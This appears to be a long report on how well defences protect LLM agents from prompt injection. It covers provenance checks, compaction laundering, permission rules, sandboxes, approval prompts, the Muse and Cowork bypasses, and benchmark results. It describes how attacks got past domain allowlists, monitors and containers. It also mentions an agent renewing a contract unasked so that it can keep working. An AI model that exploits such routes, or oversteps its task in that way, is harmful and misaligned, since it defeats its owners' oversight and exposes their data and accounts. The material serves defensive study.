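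With OpenAI's o3-mini model, Prudentia completed 59.1 per cent of AgentDojo tasks without asking the owner anything, compared with 50.1 per cent for FIDES and 24.3 per cent for an ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES across all the tasks it completed (19.2 against 36.8), but it completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2 against 75.7 per cent).

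These counts come from runs without attacks, and the researchers assumed that the owner would approve every request. In a real attack, a mistaken endorsement could do more harm than a mistaken approval, because once the owner endorses a hostile email, the planner treats its contents as trusted and can take several actions without further approval. Approving each call separately would give the owner more chances to notice the attack.

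### Missing and mistaken labels

Neither real mailboxes nor AgentDojo comes with labels, so software has to infer them. The people allowed to read an email are presumably its sender and recipients, although one of them may have shared it more widely. Mail servers can verify the domain an email came from, but a trusted colleague may forward a stranger's message, and the stranger's words would then arrive under the colleague's name.

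A label that assigns text too much trust disables the protection without warning. OpenClaw once labeled incoming email as the owner's words when passing it to its model. A taint-tracking system that relied on that label would have treated the context as trusted and allowed any action requested in the email.

Costa and colleagues suggest that a system could relabel an untrusted document as trusted if a classifier finds no injection in it. They warn that this can weaken the guarantee, and Nasr and colleagues fooled such classifiers easily, which supports the warning. Developers also have to describe what each tool returns and what it can affect. *APPA* (2026) lets them do this gradually, so an agent can use tools that nobody has labelled yet.

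### Influence through rewording and memory

Labels can also get lost when a model rewords text or when an agent saves it for later. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, distinguish three ways for outside text to influence an action. Its content can appear in the action, perhaps reworded. It can change which action the agent takes without any of its content appearing in that action. Or the agent can store it in memory and use it days later, in a different session.

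The tool NeuroTaint examines a record of what the agent did. It first looks for copied or similar text, comparing both wording and meaning. If it finds none, it uses a language model to judge whether the agent would have made the same call if something neutral had replaced the outside text. It also saves labels with the agent's memories, so it can trace a note from Monday that affects a report on Thursday.

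The researchers built 400 test scenarios, half of which contained a real influence. NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 influences and raised 16 false alarms. A baseline modelled on FIDES found 108 and raised 106 false alarms. NeuroTaint scored 0.928 and the baseline 0.522 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed influences and false alarms.

The comparison doesn't show that FIDES would have let the other 92 influences through. Within a single context, FIDES assumes that everything influenced the call, so it should raise too many alarms but miss little. The baseline also flagged nothing in four of the 20 agent frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its misses and may reflect how the researchers connected it to them. The point about memory is more serious, because labels that exist only during a session disappear when it ends, and an untrusted note could then return as ordinary saved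 text.

NeuroTaint works after the fact, so it can't block an action. Most of its misses involved text that the agent had repeatedly reworded or retrieved from memory. It could still help an investigator connect an email to a later payment. Most reports of real attacks lack that kind of evidence.

### When the agent summarises a long conversation

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a conversation approaches that limit, the surrounding software has a model summarise the earlier part and continues from the summary. This process, called compaction, mixes the owner's words with everyone else's. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) points out that every long session undergoes compaction, whether or not the agent has a memory feature.

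The label on the summary then determines how much the agent can do. Under the join rule, one email from a stranger would make the whole summary untrusted, including the owner's instructions, and the agent would lose its authority to carry them out. If the software instead treats the summary as the owner's words, the stranger's text gains the owner's authority. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,108 automatic compactions in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. In every one, the software inserted the summary as a user message.

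Researchers studied how compacting an agent's conversation history into a summary affects Progent, a defence that derives a list of permitted tool calls from the user's request. They set Progent to derive a new list for each request, because a list fixed at the start of a session blocked most later tasks. In one example, a user asks a banking agent about spending in March, and a transaction contains an instruction to pay the attacker. Progent blocks the payment because the user asked only a question. After compaction, the summary lists the blocked payment as unfinished work. Progent then treats the summary as the user's request and permits a transfer to the attacker.

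The models that wrote the summaries often flagged planted instructions but rarely flagged false facts. In one test, the user had said which account the rent should go to, and an attacker's notice gave a different one. When one model wrote permissions from a leading model's summary, those permissions allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91 per cent of cases. The figure was 59 per cent when another model wrote the permissions, and zero when they were derived from the user's own words.

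A better summary can't fully solve this. Let p_L be the chance that a check accepts an account number from a genuine notice, and p_A the chance that it accepts one from a forgery. Fei and colleagues proved that any check based on the text alone satisfies

p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

The right-hand side measures how different genuine and forged texts are, from 0 if nothing distinguishes them to 1 if they never look alike. If forgeries have the same form and kind of content as genuine notices, a check that accepts 90 per cent of genuine notices must also accept 90 per cent of forgeries.

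Their fix lets the agent continue from the summary but gives the permission system only the user's original messages. The software marks each message with a cryptographic tag when it arrives and copies it word for word at each compaction. It also checks that the list of messages is complete and in order, so an attacker can't bring back an old request or remove a cancellation. If any check fails, the agent gets no permissions, so an attacker might stop the agent from working but can't add a permission. The researchers re-ran 40 attacked AgentDojo episodes with this fix, and no attacker's action went through. The fix can't help when the user relies on a document for the account number, because the user's messages then don't contain it.

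### Rules about where each value came from

Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*, most of whom also worked on AutoDojo, take a different approach to label creep. Their system doesn't restrict the agent for having read a stranger's text. When the agent wants to change something or send data out, ROPE checks where the sensitive parts of the call came from, such as the payee of a transfer. It normally accepts a value from one of three places:

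- the owner's request or account identity
- a message from someone the owner named, if the platform has verified the sender
- protected fields in the owner's own records, such as past transactions

Developers first list the tools that can do harm and set a default rule for each sensitive value. At the start of a task, a model called the router reads the owner's request and adjusts those rules without seeing outside content. If the owner asks the agent to send a summary back to Lily, the router can accept an address from Lily's verified emails. Ordinary code then checks each call and requires the whole value to appear in an accepted source, so a trusted message that mentions notevil.com wouldn't let an attacker's evil.com pass.

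Under these rules, an agent asked to send Bob a document could use an address from Bob's own verified email, but not one found only in meeting notes that other people can edit, because ROPE can't identify who wrote each line.

The researchers proved that if a value's source matters under the task's rules, the agent can't use a value that appears only in text an attacker could have written. The proof assumes that the platform identifies senders correctly, that the owner's records stay clean and that the developers' list is complete. The proof doesn't show that the owner wants the action, so an attacker could still steer the agent towards the wrong one of the owner's legitimate contacts.

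Results on AgentDyn, the benchmark on which CaMeL completed no tasks, show the benefit of letting the agent read freely. An undefended GPT-4o-mini agent completed 46.7 per cent of the tasks, and 49.6 per cent of attacks succeeded. With ROPE, the agent completed 36.7 per cent of the tasks, and 0.3 per cent of attacks succeeded. Among the other defences with a comparably low attack success rate, the best completed 18.3 per cent of the tasks.

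Much of this depends on a capable router, which was Claude Opus 4.8 in these tests. Cheaper routers relaxed the default rules too often, and with one of them the attack success rate rose to 5.8 per cent. Forbidding routers to relax any rule cut that rate to zero, but the cheaper routers then completed only 15 to 18 per cent of the tasks.

Across AgentDyn and AgentDojo, 51 of the fixed attacks succeeded against ROPE. In 23, the harm was in the agent's reply to its owner, such as a recommendation for the attacker's hotel. In another 21, the agent put harmful content into something it was allowed to send. In one case, the owner asked the agent to send Alice a summary of an article, and the agent also sent her a phishing link from the article. ROPE had checked that Alice was an acceptable recipient, but it has no rule for judging free text. In the remaining seven, the owner had left a sensitive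 value entirely to text that an attacker could write.

The same limit stops some legitimate tasks. In one test without any attack, the owner asked the agent to fetch an electricity bill and pay it according to the instructions in the bill. The payee's account number appeared only in the bill, so ROPE blocked the payment. Of the 96 failed tasks in which ROPE had blocked a call, 83 failed for this reason. A verified signature on the bill could make it an acceptable source, but Ma and colleagues note that platforms supply this kind of evidence unevenly.

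## What do restricted permissions, sandboxes and approval prompts add?

FIDES and ROPE depend on knowing where text came from, and that information is often missing from a mailbox. Developers can also use methods much older than language models to restrict what an agent can do, no matter whose text it follows. They can give it only the permissions its current task needs (the principle of least privilege), run it in a sandbox, limit the addresses it may contact, and make it ask its owner before it does anything serious. These measures limit the damage after someone has fooled the model, but they don't make it harder to fool.

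### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a guideline for deciding how much power an agent should have at one time. It names three properties:

- the agent can process text from untrustworthy sources
- the agent can reach private data or sensitive systems
- the agent can change things or communicate with the outside world

Meta argues that an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in a session until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. A new session begins when the agent restarts with a fresh context. If a task needs all three properties at once, the agent needs human approval or another reliable check on its actions.

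As with Willison's lethal trifecta, removing any one property should prevent the worst outcomes even if the model follows every instruction in a hostile email. Meta gives the example of an email assistant, which can follow the rule in three ways.

| What the assistant lacks | Meta's example | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers' text | It reads only mail from trustworthy senders, such as close friends | A friend forwards a stranger's message, or a criminal takes over the friend's account |
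| Private data and sensitive systems | It runs where there is nothing sensitive, such as in a test environment | It sends spam |
| Freedom to send | It sends new mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | It gives its owner a false summary, or the person approves a bad draft without reading it |

Most owners would want the assistant that can't send messages freely, because one that reads only friends' mail can't help with a message from a new customer, and one with no private data can't manage a mailbox. Meta acknowledges that its rule doesn't prevent spam, false answers or careless approvals, and calls it a supplement to least privilege.

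An agent may also move from one pair of properties to another within a session. In Meta's example, the agent researches something on the open web, then permanently loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. It can't safely regain that ability later in the session because untrusted text from the web is still in its context.

### Can two properties still do harm?

Willison objects that an agent can delete a calendar without reading anything private. But the second property covers sensitive systems as well as private data, and a calendar that its owner relies on is arguably a sensitive system. If so, the agent has all three properties and already needs supervision.

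This answers the objection but makes the rule less helpful for personal agents. Nearly everything a personal agent can change belongs to its owner, so it can rarely have real power over the owner's affairs without access to something sensitive. Meta's closest example is a research assistant that fills in web forms using a browser that isn't signed in to any accounts.

It can also be hard to tell which properties an agent has. Before EchoLeak, a developer might have thought that Microsoft 365 Copilot lacked the power to communicate, because it couldn't send email.

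A list of trusted recipients can fail for the same reason, even when the only recipient is the user. Willison (2026) describes a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork that was published in May. Copilot Cowork could email its own user without approval, and the messages could contain images from outside websites, so opening one could send an attacker links for downloading the user's files.

Counting properties by session misses anything the agent saves. If an assistant loads an old note about a stranger's email in a new session, it has taken in untrusted text again. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* warns that a growing share of what agents read at startup comes from earlier sessions, including memories and working files, and that an injection in any of it is reloaded every time the agent starts.

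### Progent and the question of who writes the rules

The Rule of Two applies to a whole session. Progent, which researchers led from the University of California, Berkeley published in 2025, applies written rules to every tool call. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids its use, and can set conditions on the details of the call. If an owner asks an agent to pay the rent and tell the landlord, the rules might be:

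- allow the agent to read messages and past transactions
- allow a transfer if it goes to the account number the owner gave and is no larger than the rent
- allow an email if the landlord is the only recipient

When the model proposes a tool call, ordinary code checks that tool's rules in order of priority and applies the first match. If no rule allows the call, the software blocks it. It can then stop the task, ask the owner, or tell the model about the block so the model can try something else. A hostile email might cause the model to try to pay someone the rules don't allow, but the payment wouldn't go through.

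Developers can write rules that suit everyone who uses an agent, such as one that forbids deleting backups, and owners can add their own. Neither can easily write rules in advance for every request, because details such as the correct payee may change from task to task. Progent can therefore have a language model write rules from the owner's request and revise them as the task goes on.

Handwritten rules are predictable, but they tend to be either too broad to stop much or too narrow to be useful. A model can write rules to fit the task, but the protection then depends on that model and what it reads. In Fei and colleagues' banking example, Progent allowed the attacker's payment when its rules came from a summary of the conversation instead of the user's own words.

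Progent checks the details of a call but, unlike CaMeL and ROPE, doesn't track where they came from. A rule can't help with an address found only in meeting notes until somebody decides whether to allow it.

Some unwanted actions also satisfy every condition about recipients and amounts. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, describes a hypothetical invoice-processing agent that notices a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so it can keep working. The vendor and price may be acceptable, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. OpenAI recommends limiting the agent's authority to the task and requiring separate approval for any new commitment. To enforce that limit with Progent, somebody would have to foresee the difference between paying an invoice and renewing a contract,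 even though both may use the same payment tool.

### Claude Cowork and the permitted domain

Limits on outbound network traffic can stop stolen data from leaving, whatever the model does. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs the code it writes in a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) on the user's desktop. The code can reach the folders the user has chosen but not the rest of the computer. A proxy, a program that all network traffic has to pass through, allowed connections only to approved domains.

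In January 2026, Willison reported that PromptArmor had found a way past the list of approved domains. A file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions that took advantage of Claude's permission to read the other files there. Claude uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account through Anthropic's own service for developers. The proxy allowed the upload because that service's domain was on the list, as it had to be for Cowork to work.

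Anthropic changed the proxy so that it accepts only requests carrying a token issued to that virtual machine. A request with an attacker's credentials now fails, even though it goes to the same domain. Anthropic put this check inside the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer.

Anthropic now treats each domain on such a list as permission for everything an agent can do there. That view also fits the thefts through Microsoft Teams and Google Forms. A better control would specify the operation and the account as well as the domain, so that an agent could query Anthropic's service but not upload a file to a stranger's account.

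Some mistakes with these lists are more obvious. In November 2025, Google's coding tool Antigravity limited its browser to a list of domains, but the default list included a service for recording and inspecting incoming requests. PromptArmor used it to receive stolen passwords and code. Antigravity also refused to open certain private files directly, but according to Willison, the model read them with its command tool instead.

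Anthropic tried a stricter control for web pages in its ordinary Claude chat product. Claude could open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that appeared on a page it had already opened, so it couldn't make up an address containing private data. But in July 2026, Willison reported that Ayush Paul had found a way around this: a hostile site could offer Claude many links, and Claude's choices could reveal information one piece at a time. Paul extracted a user's name, home city and employer this way. Anthropic fixed the flaw by no longer letting Claude follow links on the pages it opens, which also removes a normal part of browsing.

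Outbound controls are still useful despite these failures. In February 2026 an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but also told it to send out the employee's cloud credentials. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. According to Anthropic, there was nothing unusual for the model or a classifier to detect, because the instruction came from the user. Blocking the outgoing request would have stopped the theft, and so would keeping the credentials where Claude couldn't read them.

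### How Meta built Muse

Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, for adults in the United States on 8 September 2026. Users can message it in its own app or in WhatsApp. SecurityWeek's *Meta Launches Personal AI Agent, Muse, Emphasizes Safety and Privacy* reports that Muse can send email, book travel, fill in forms and negotiate for its user. It can also make purchases. Muse therefore has all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two.

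Meta expected some attacks on its agent, Muse, to succeed. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) describes a system designed "to assume the agent may be under attack and limit the potential damage". Each user gets a separate virtual machine in Meta's cloud. Muse runs inside it in a container, a walled-off part of the system with its own files and restricted powers. A program with full control of the container is supposed to have very little power over the rest of the machine.

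More sensitive parts run outside the container. One stores the passwords and access tokens for the user's connected accounts and never passes them to Muse. Muse therefore can't reveal them, though it can still request actions on the accounts. Other models check the inputs and outputs of Muse's main model for signs of prompt injection.

A monitor called Sentinel controls outgoing traffic from Muse, Meta's personal AI agent. Meta promised in *Introducing Muse* (2026) that nothing Muse did would reach the internet without Sentinel's approval, and that Sentinel would ask the user when necessary. The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* says that Sentinel treats reading and writing differently. Users can decide whether Muse may only read their email or also send it, according to Fast Company Middle East.

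Sheasha also announced rewards of up to $300,000 for outsiders who report flaws, including up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user. Researchers found problems with the design within a few weeks.

### Trouble at the outer wall

Meta had itself found serious flaws in the boundary between a user's virtual machine and the Meta systems that run it. *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) cites internal documents and an unnamed source at Meta who said that at least one flaw could have let an ordinary Muse user reach sensitive internal databases. Engineers began urgently fixing the flaws on 27 August, less than two weeks before the launch. They also reduced what Muse's machines could reach inside Meta and limited which network destinations they could connect to.

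The source called some of the protections "half-baked" and said many senior engineers thought a large data breach was inevitable. That is one insider's view, and Koebler notes that a security push before a big launch isn't unusual. Meta told him it was proud of its work to make Muse safe. The episode shows that a virtual machine, like other software, has flaws. One flaw in this case was related to a Linux bug made public only in July.

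Later in September, an outside researcher reported a different problem through the reward programme. Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026), a Reuters story, says the flaw could have given an attacker access to a user's virtual machine. Meta responded by strengthening a safety warning.

### What NebuSec found

On 20 November 2026 the security company NebuSec published an attack on Muse that began with a malicious web page. *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that when Muse opened the page, the attacker could alter the user's conversations and stored memories and copy them to an outside server. Muse showed the user no approval prompt.

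In *Meta Muse*, Cornelißen (2026) divides the attack into three parts. A flaw in Muse's built-in browser let the page run code inside the container. Sentinel then misclassified certain outgoing requests and let the data leave. Finally, a flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, let the researchers break out of the container and take full control of the virtual machine.

| Part of the system | Before the researchers left the container | After they left it |
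|---|---|---|
| Conversations and memories | Copied out and altered | Exposed |
| Passwords and tokens for connected accounts | Not reached | Exposed |
| Sentinel | Let the data out without asking | Exposed, and traffic could bypass it |
| Other users' machines | Not reached | Not reached |
| The shared server underneath | Not reached | Not reached |

Unlike most of the attacks on Copilot, Gemini and Superhuman, this one used a page that exploited a bug in the browser. On Cornelißen's account, the attacker didn't have to persuade the model of anything once Muse had opened the page, so a model that ignored every hidden instruction would have been just as exposed. Anyone who gives an agent a browser also has to keep that browser patched, including the parts the agent uses for minor jobs such as turning a page into a PDF.

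NebuSec said each control had worked as designed, which is hard to reconcile with Sentinel's part in the attack. Meta may still have literally kept its promise, because Sentinel did let the requests through, but a user who read that promise would have expected to be asked before a stranger received their conversations.

The layers failed together partly because of where Meta had put them. Sentinel and the stored passwords were outside the container but inside the same virtual machine, where everything shared one kernel, so a single kernel flaw was enough to expose both. Cornelißen suggests that a monitor outside the machine would be harder to bypass. Claude Cowork keeps its users' credentials outside its virtual machine, so full control of that machine wouldn't reveal them. But the proxy check that Anthropic added after PromptArmor's attack is inside the virtual machine, much like Sentinel.

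Meta had built the virtual machines largely to keep users separate, and that separation held. NebuSec reached one user's machine and went no further. For that user, though, the loss could include all the information Muse had and every account it could use. Passwords that expire quickly or give access to only a few functions would reduce what an attacker gets from a store like this.

NebuSec says it reported the flaws to Meta, which fixed them all before publication. The Hacker News reported on 21 November that Meta had neither confirmed the fixes publicly nor commented on the research. Cornelißen writes that, according to NebuSec, no real users were affected, but The Hacker News points out that the published research doesn't address whether anyone accessed user data before the fixes. The attack was certainly a laboratory test, but only Meta is likely to have records showing whether someone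 else had found the same flaws first.

Meta has also promised a version of Muse, due by the end of 2026, that encrypts the whole virtual machine with a key held by the user. This should make the data harder for Meta to read, but it probably wouldn't have stopped NebuSec, because the attack took place inside the running machine, where the agent has to decrypt its data to use it.

### What approval prompts catch

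An approval prompt works best when the agent proposes an action with no obvious connection to the request. An owner who asked for a summary and is then asked to approve a payment has a good chance of noticing that something is wrong. Such prompts might have stopped the theft of emails through Codex.

An approval prompt has to appear for the right actions, and before they take effect. Sentinel could ask Muse's users for permission, but it didn't treat the stolen conversations as something that required it. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, researchers reported three flaws in Claude Code that let the settings in a stranger's code folder take effect before the user had said whether they trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's agreement before reading those settings.

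Software that acts on a click must also verify that a person made it. In July 2026, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported a flaw in Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that can read a user's mail and documents. A click starts one of several built-in tasks, and Manifold Security found that another extension could fake that click. The attack worked only if the user had already installed the hostile extension. Manifold rated the flaw's severity as high, or critical if the user had turned on a setting that lets Claude act without asking.

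Even an approval prompt that works perfectly controls only the action that triggers it. In an example from OpenAI, an agent reads customer records and drafts replies. A person can approve each reply before it is sent, but the agent has already read the records and may be able to disclose them by another route. The owner of a personal agent could refuse to send a suspicious email and still lose data through an image in the agent's explanation of the email.

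### The evidence on fatigue

Anthropic found that people using Claude Code approved about 93 per cent of its permission requests. This doesn't show how often people approve a harmful request, because one would expect a high approval rate for any agent that mostly behaves well. If one request in a thousand were harmful, someone who judged every request correctly would approve 99.9 per cent of them.

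Anthropic also says that people pay less attention to each request as the number of requests grows, and that this appeared within weeks of Claude Code's launch. It gives no measurement of attention, but the claim is plausible, and the company had little reason to publicise a weakness in its own product. In its usage data, experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, and they also interrupt Claude more often while it is working. So some of them have moved from checking each step to watching for signs of trouble, which takes both skill and constant attention.

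One remedy is to ask the user for approval less often. Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code in which Claude can read files and change those in its working folder, but can't use the network by default. Because a mistake inside the sandbox can do less harm, Claude no longer has to ask about most of what it does there. The number of prompts fell by 84 per cent, and those that remain should be more likely to matter.

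Another remedy is to have a model answer routine approval prompts, as Claude Code's auto mode does. It wrongly blocks about 0.4 per cent of harmless commands and misses about 17 per cent of "overeager" actions, in which Claude does more than its user wanted. Those figures describe an agent that goes too far by itself, so they don't measure how often auto mode would catch an action that an attacker had made look routine. Rehberger's web page showed that such an attack can get past auto mode. Anthropic describes the mode as one layer of protection inside a sandbox, not a replacement for the sandbox.

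### Does the prompt show enough to judge?

A person can only approve an action sensibly if the prompt shows what will happen. OpenAI advises companies to show reviewers the proposed effect, what it will change and where any data will go, not just the name of a familiar service. A prompt such as "Allow the agent to use Google Calendar?" gives the owner very little information. In the attack on Gemini that Miggo reported, a useful prompt would have shown that the agent was about to copy details of private meetings into an event that someone else could read.

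Some facts are hard to put in an approval prompt because the software doesn't have them. For example, the prompt can show an address and where the agent found it, but not whether the address is really Bob's. The owner may not know, and someone in a hurry may assume that the agent has checked.

An approval prompt can also be accurate but hard for the user to understand. Developers can usually read the commands in Claude Code's prompts. Anthropic doesn't expect the office workers who use Cowork to do so, which is one reason it gave Cowork a virtual machine with fixed limits. Cowork users can also share a folder so that Claude can read and change files but never delete them. They only have to understand that setting once, rather than judge a series of deletion commands later.

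Cowork's limits don't cover local MCP servers, which Anthropic moved out of the virtual machine because running them inside caused practical problems. Anthropic treats these servers like any other software the user decides to install, so the user must again judge which combinations of tools are safe. The calendar attack on Claude Desktop showed that this is difficult.

### What OpenAI, Microsoft and Google advise or ship

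OpenAI's guide, published in August 2026, recommends much of what Meta had tried to build. It says agents should have narrow, short-lived credentials kept out of the model's context, and untrusted text should never authorise a consequential action by itself. OpenAI also tells companies to test tools in combination, because an agent that can both read sensitive data and send messages could be used to steal that data. Companies may use models to assess whether an action is safe, but OpenAI says this assessment should never be the only protection against something that must not happen automatically.

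This is sensible advice, but OpenAI hasn't always followed it in its own products. Four months earlier, Codex had both of those abilities and no approval step between them. The guide is also written for companies with security staff who can keep an inventory of agents, review their logs and revoke their access. Someone who connects an agent to a personal mailbox has nobody to do that work, so the protection has to be in the product when they install it.

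Microsoft gives similar advice but puts less weight on asking people. Jaloza (2026), in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment*, draws on Microsoft's experience with an agent that helps run cloud services. Human review makes such an agent safer but less independent, while permanent credentials make it more independent but less safe. Microsoft recommends leaving the agent free inside its environment and enforcing the limits from outside, where the agent can't reach them. It argues that having the most approval steps doesn't make a platform the safest. NebuSec's attack supports keeping the limits out of the agent's reach, since Muse couldn't reach Sentinel until the attack exploited the kernel flaw.

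Google has relied on a mixture of confirmation requests and filters for Gemini, but took a more permissive approach with Antigravity. In November 2025, according to Willison, Google listed data theft and code execution through prompt injection of its browser agent as known issues that it was working to fix, so researchers couldn't claim a reward for reporting them. Less than a year later, Meta was offering up to $130,000 for a successful injection against a single Muse user.

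## Which defences hold against attackers who know how they work?

The defences with the best record are CaMeL and ROPE, which check where the details of an action came from, and Progent, which restricts what an agent may do. Nobody has attacked them as hard as Nasr and colleagues attacked spotlighting, detectors and specially trained models, so their record may partly reflect easier tests. CaMeL often leaves the agent unable to finish its work, and Progent does almost nothing against attacks that corrupt a task the owner asked for.

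### The results side by side

Some figures in the table come from a defence's own designers. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) tests its own permission rules, and *SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) tests its own new check on where an agent sends data or money. Other groups mostly tested other people's systems. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) tests seven defences against attacks that change the result of the owner's own task. Ma and colleagues used AutoDojo, which rewrites an attack to work better against the defence in place. Where a cell has two figures, the first is without the defence and the second is with it.

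| Type of defence | Example | Tester and model | Attack | Attack success rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking untrusted text | Spotlighting | Ma and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | Adaptive | 52.4%, 46.8% | 66.7%, 59.6% |
| Training the model | Meta SecAlign | Nasr and colleagues, the trained model | Adaptive | 96% with the defence | – |
| Detector | PIGuard | Ma and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | Adaptive | 52.4%, 28.0% | 66.7%, 43.9% |
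| Separate planner and reader | CaMeL | Ma and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | Adaptive | 52.4%, 0.0% | 66.7%, 26.3% |
| Taint tracking | FIDES | Costa and colleagues, GPT-4o | Fixed | 152 successes, 0 | 84%, 50% |
| Checking where values came from | ROPE | Ma and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | Adaptive | 52.4%, 4.4% | 66.7%, 59.6% |
| Checking where values came from | SPILLWAY | Lim and colleagues, mean of three models | Fixed | 30.5%, 0.0% | 54.0%, 52.2% |
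| Permission rules | Progent | Shi and colleagues, GPT-4o | Fixed | 39.9%, 1.0% | Little change |
| Permission rules | Progent | Ma and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | Adaptive | 52.4%, 7.7% | 66.7%, 63.2% |
| Permission rules | Progent | Narisetty and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Adaptive | 25.8% (fixed attack), 2.6% | 45.2%, 25.8%, both under attack |
| Permission rules | Progent | Zhang and colleagues, mean of five models | Fixed, altering the owner's task | 17.0%, 15.4% | 95.3%, 74.9% |

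Only the rows from Ma and colleagues are directly comparable, because they have the same model, tasks and attacker. In the other rows, attack success rates against undefended agents already range from 17 to 40 per cent.

The term "adaptive" also covers very different attackers. Nasr and colleagues knew each defence in detail and had a large computing budget. Narisetty and colleagues wrote one attack by hand with Progent in mind. AutoDojo's attacker doesn't know which defence it faces. It rewrites its attack text over six rounds, and after each one it learns only how often the text worked.

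Each group also decided what counted as a successful attack. Shi and colleagues left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different hotel. Lim and colleagues counted only attacks that sent something to a target the user had never named. Both choices fit the purpose of the defence, but they make it easier to reach an attack success rate of zero.

### Progent's own results and the June 2026 test

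Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent, with little loss of utility, when a language model wrote and revised its rules. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent.

Progent normally asks for approval before a revision to its rules gives the agent more freedom. Shi and colleagues imitated a careless owner by having the software approve every such request. Only 6 per cent of revisions needed approval, so a real owner would face few requests. No attack succeeded when a person reviewed the rules instead, but the researchers assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness. They also tried three adaptive attacks, which raised the attack success rate only slightly.

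In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues repeated this kind of test on a much weaker agent. They work at LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on the same principle as Progent. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both to act as the agent and to write Progent's rules. They paired eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo environments with every attacker goal, and ran the full set three times. They aimed their adaptive attack at the model that revises the rules, and tried to make the harmful action look legitimate.

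| Measure | No defence, fixed attack | Progent, fixed attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks succeeding, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attacks succeeding, Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attacks succeeding, office workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Attacks succeeding, mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Tasks completed under attack, mean | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack succeeded less often overall than the fixed one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that wording meant to reassure the rule-writing model also made the instruction less forceful, so the agent was less likely to obey it. The low success rate may therefore be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defence. In banking the adaptive attack succeeded more often, but the rise from 1.9 to 3.7 per cent is about four more successes in 216 attempts.

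The office workspace results are zero because the small model, when asked to summarise a calendar, read the injected instruction and ignored it, with or without a defence. Without this environment, the means would be about 39, 6 and 4 per cent. The office workspace is also the environment closest to a personal agent's work with mail and calendars, so the test gives no evidence about how well Progent would protect that work.

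Progent reduced the attack success rate about sixfold in this test, compared with fortyfold in its designers' test. The two tests used different tasks, and a far weaker model wrote the rules in this one, so the gap doesn't show that the designers exaggerated. Progent also hampered the agent more in this test. With Progent, the agent completed 27.1 per cent of its tasks under attack, down from 45.2 per cent, and needed about 15 times as many model calls.

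Narisetty and colleagues call the result consistent with enforcement outside the model being harder to beat, but they don't call it proof. An attacker can beat a detector by finding text that it misclassifies. To beat Progent, the attacker must either get the rules changed or do harm using actions the rules already permit. If that is much harder, adapting an attack to Progent should gain the attacker little, and here it gained nothing. However, a poor attack could give the same result even against a weak defence. The researchers tested one system, one small model and one hand-written attack. They did not try an attack guided by the model's internal calculations or one that used only permitted actions. The three runs gave similar results, but they repeated the same cases, so they are little evidence of how Progent would perform on others.

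### Which defences AutoDojo weakened

AutoDojo mainly weakened defences that rely on a model to recognise malicious text. DataFilter, for example, is a model that reads each tool result and deletes instructions that seem injected. DRIFT plans a sequence of tool calls from the owner's request, removes suspicious instructions from what the agent reads, and has a model judge departures from the plan. The table gives attack success rates for a GPT-4o-mini agent on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, the benchmark of tasks that an agent can't fully plan in advance.

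| Defence | AgentDojo, fixed | AgentDojo, adaptive | AgentDyn, fixed | AgentDyn, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% | 6.6% | 14.8% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 21.4% | 36.6% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% | 8.2% | 19.1% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% | 3.6% | 7.7% |

PIGuard appeared perfect against the fixed attack, but adaptive attacks got past it, especially when the owner let outside content choose the action. In those tasks, 54.2 per cent of adaptive attacks succeeded, compared with 17.3 per cent when the owner had specified everything. When outside content chooses the action, an injection can look like ordinary information, so a filter that looks for instructions has none to detect.

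Rewriting the attack text did not help against CaMeL, Progent or ROPE on the same agent. The rates for Progent and ROPE fell, from 8.2 to 7.7 per cent and from 6.4 to 4.4 per cent. Ma and colleagues explain that AutoDojo always had to submit a new text, even if an old one worked better. A real attacker could use whichever worked best, so the higher figure is the fairer estimate. The researchers also developed the attacks on Progent and DRIFT against versions that used a cheaper helper model, so the results may understate what an attacker could do to the real defences.

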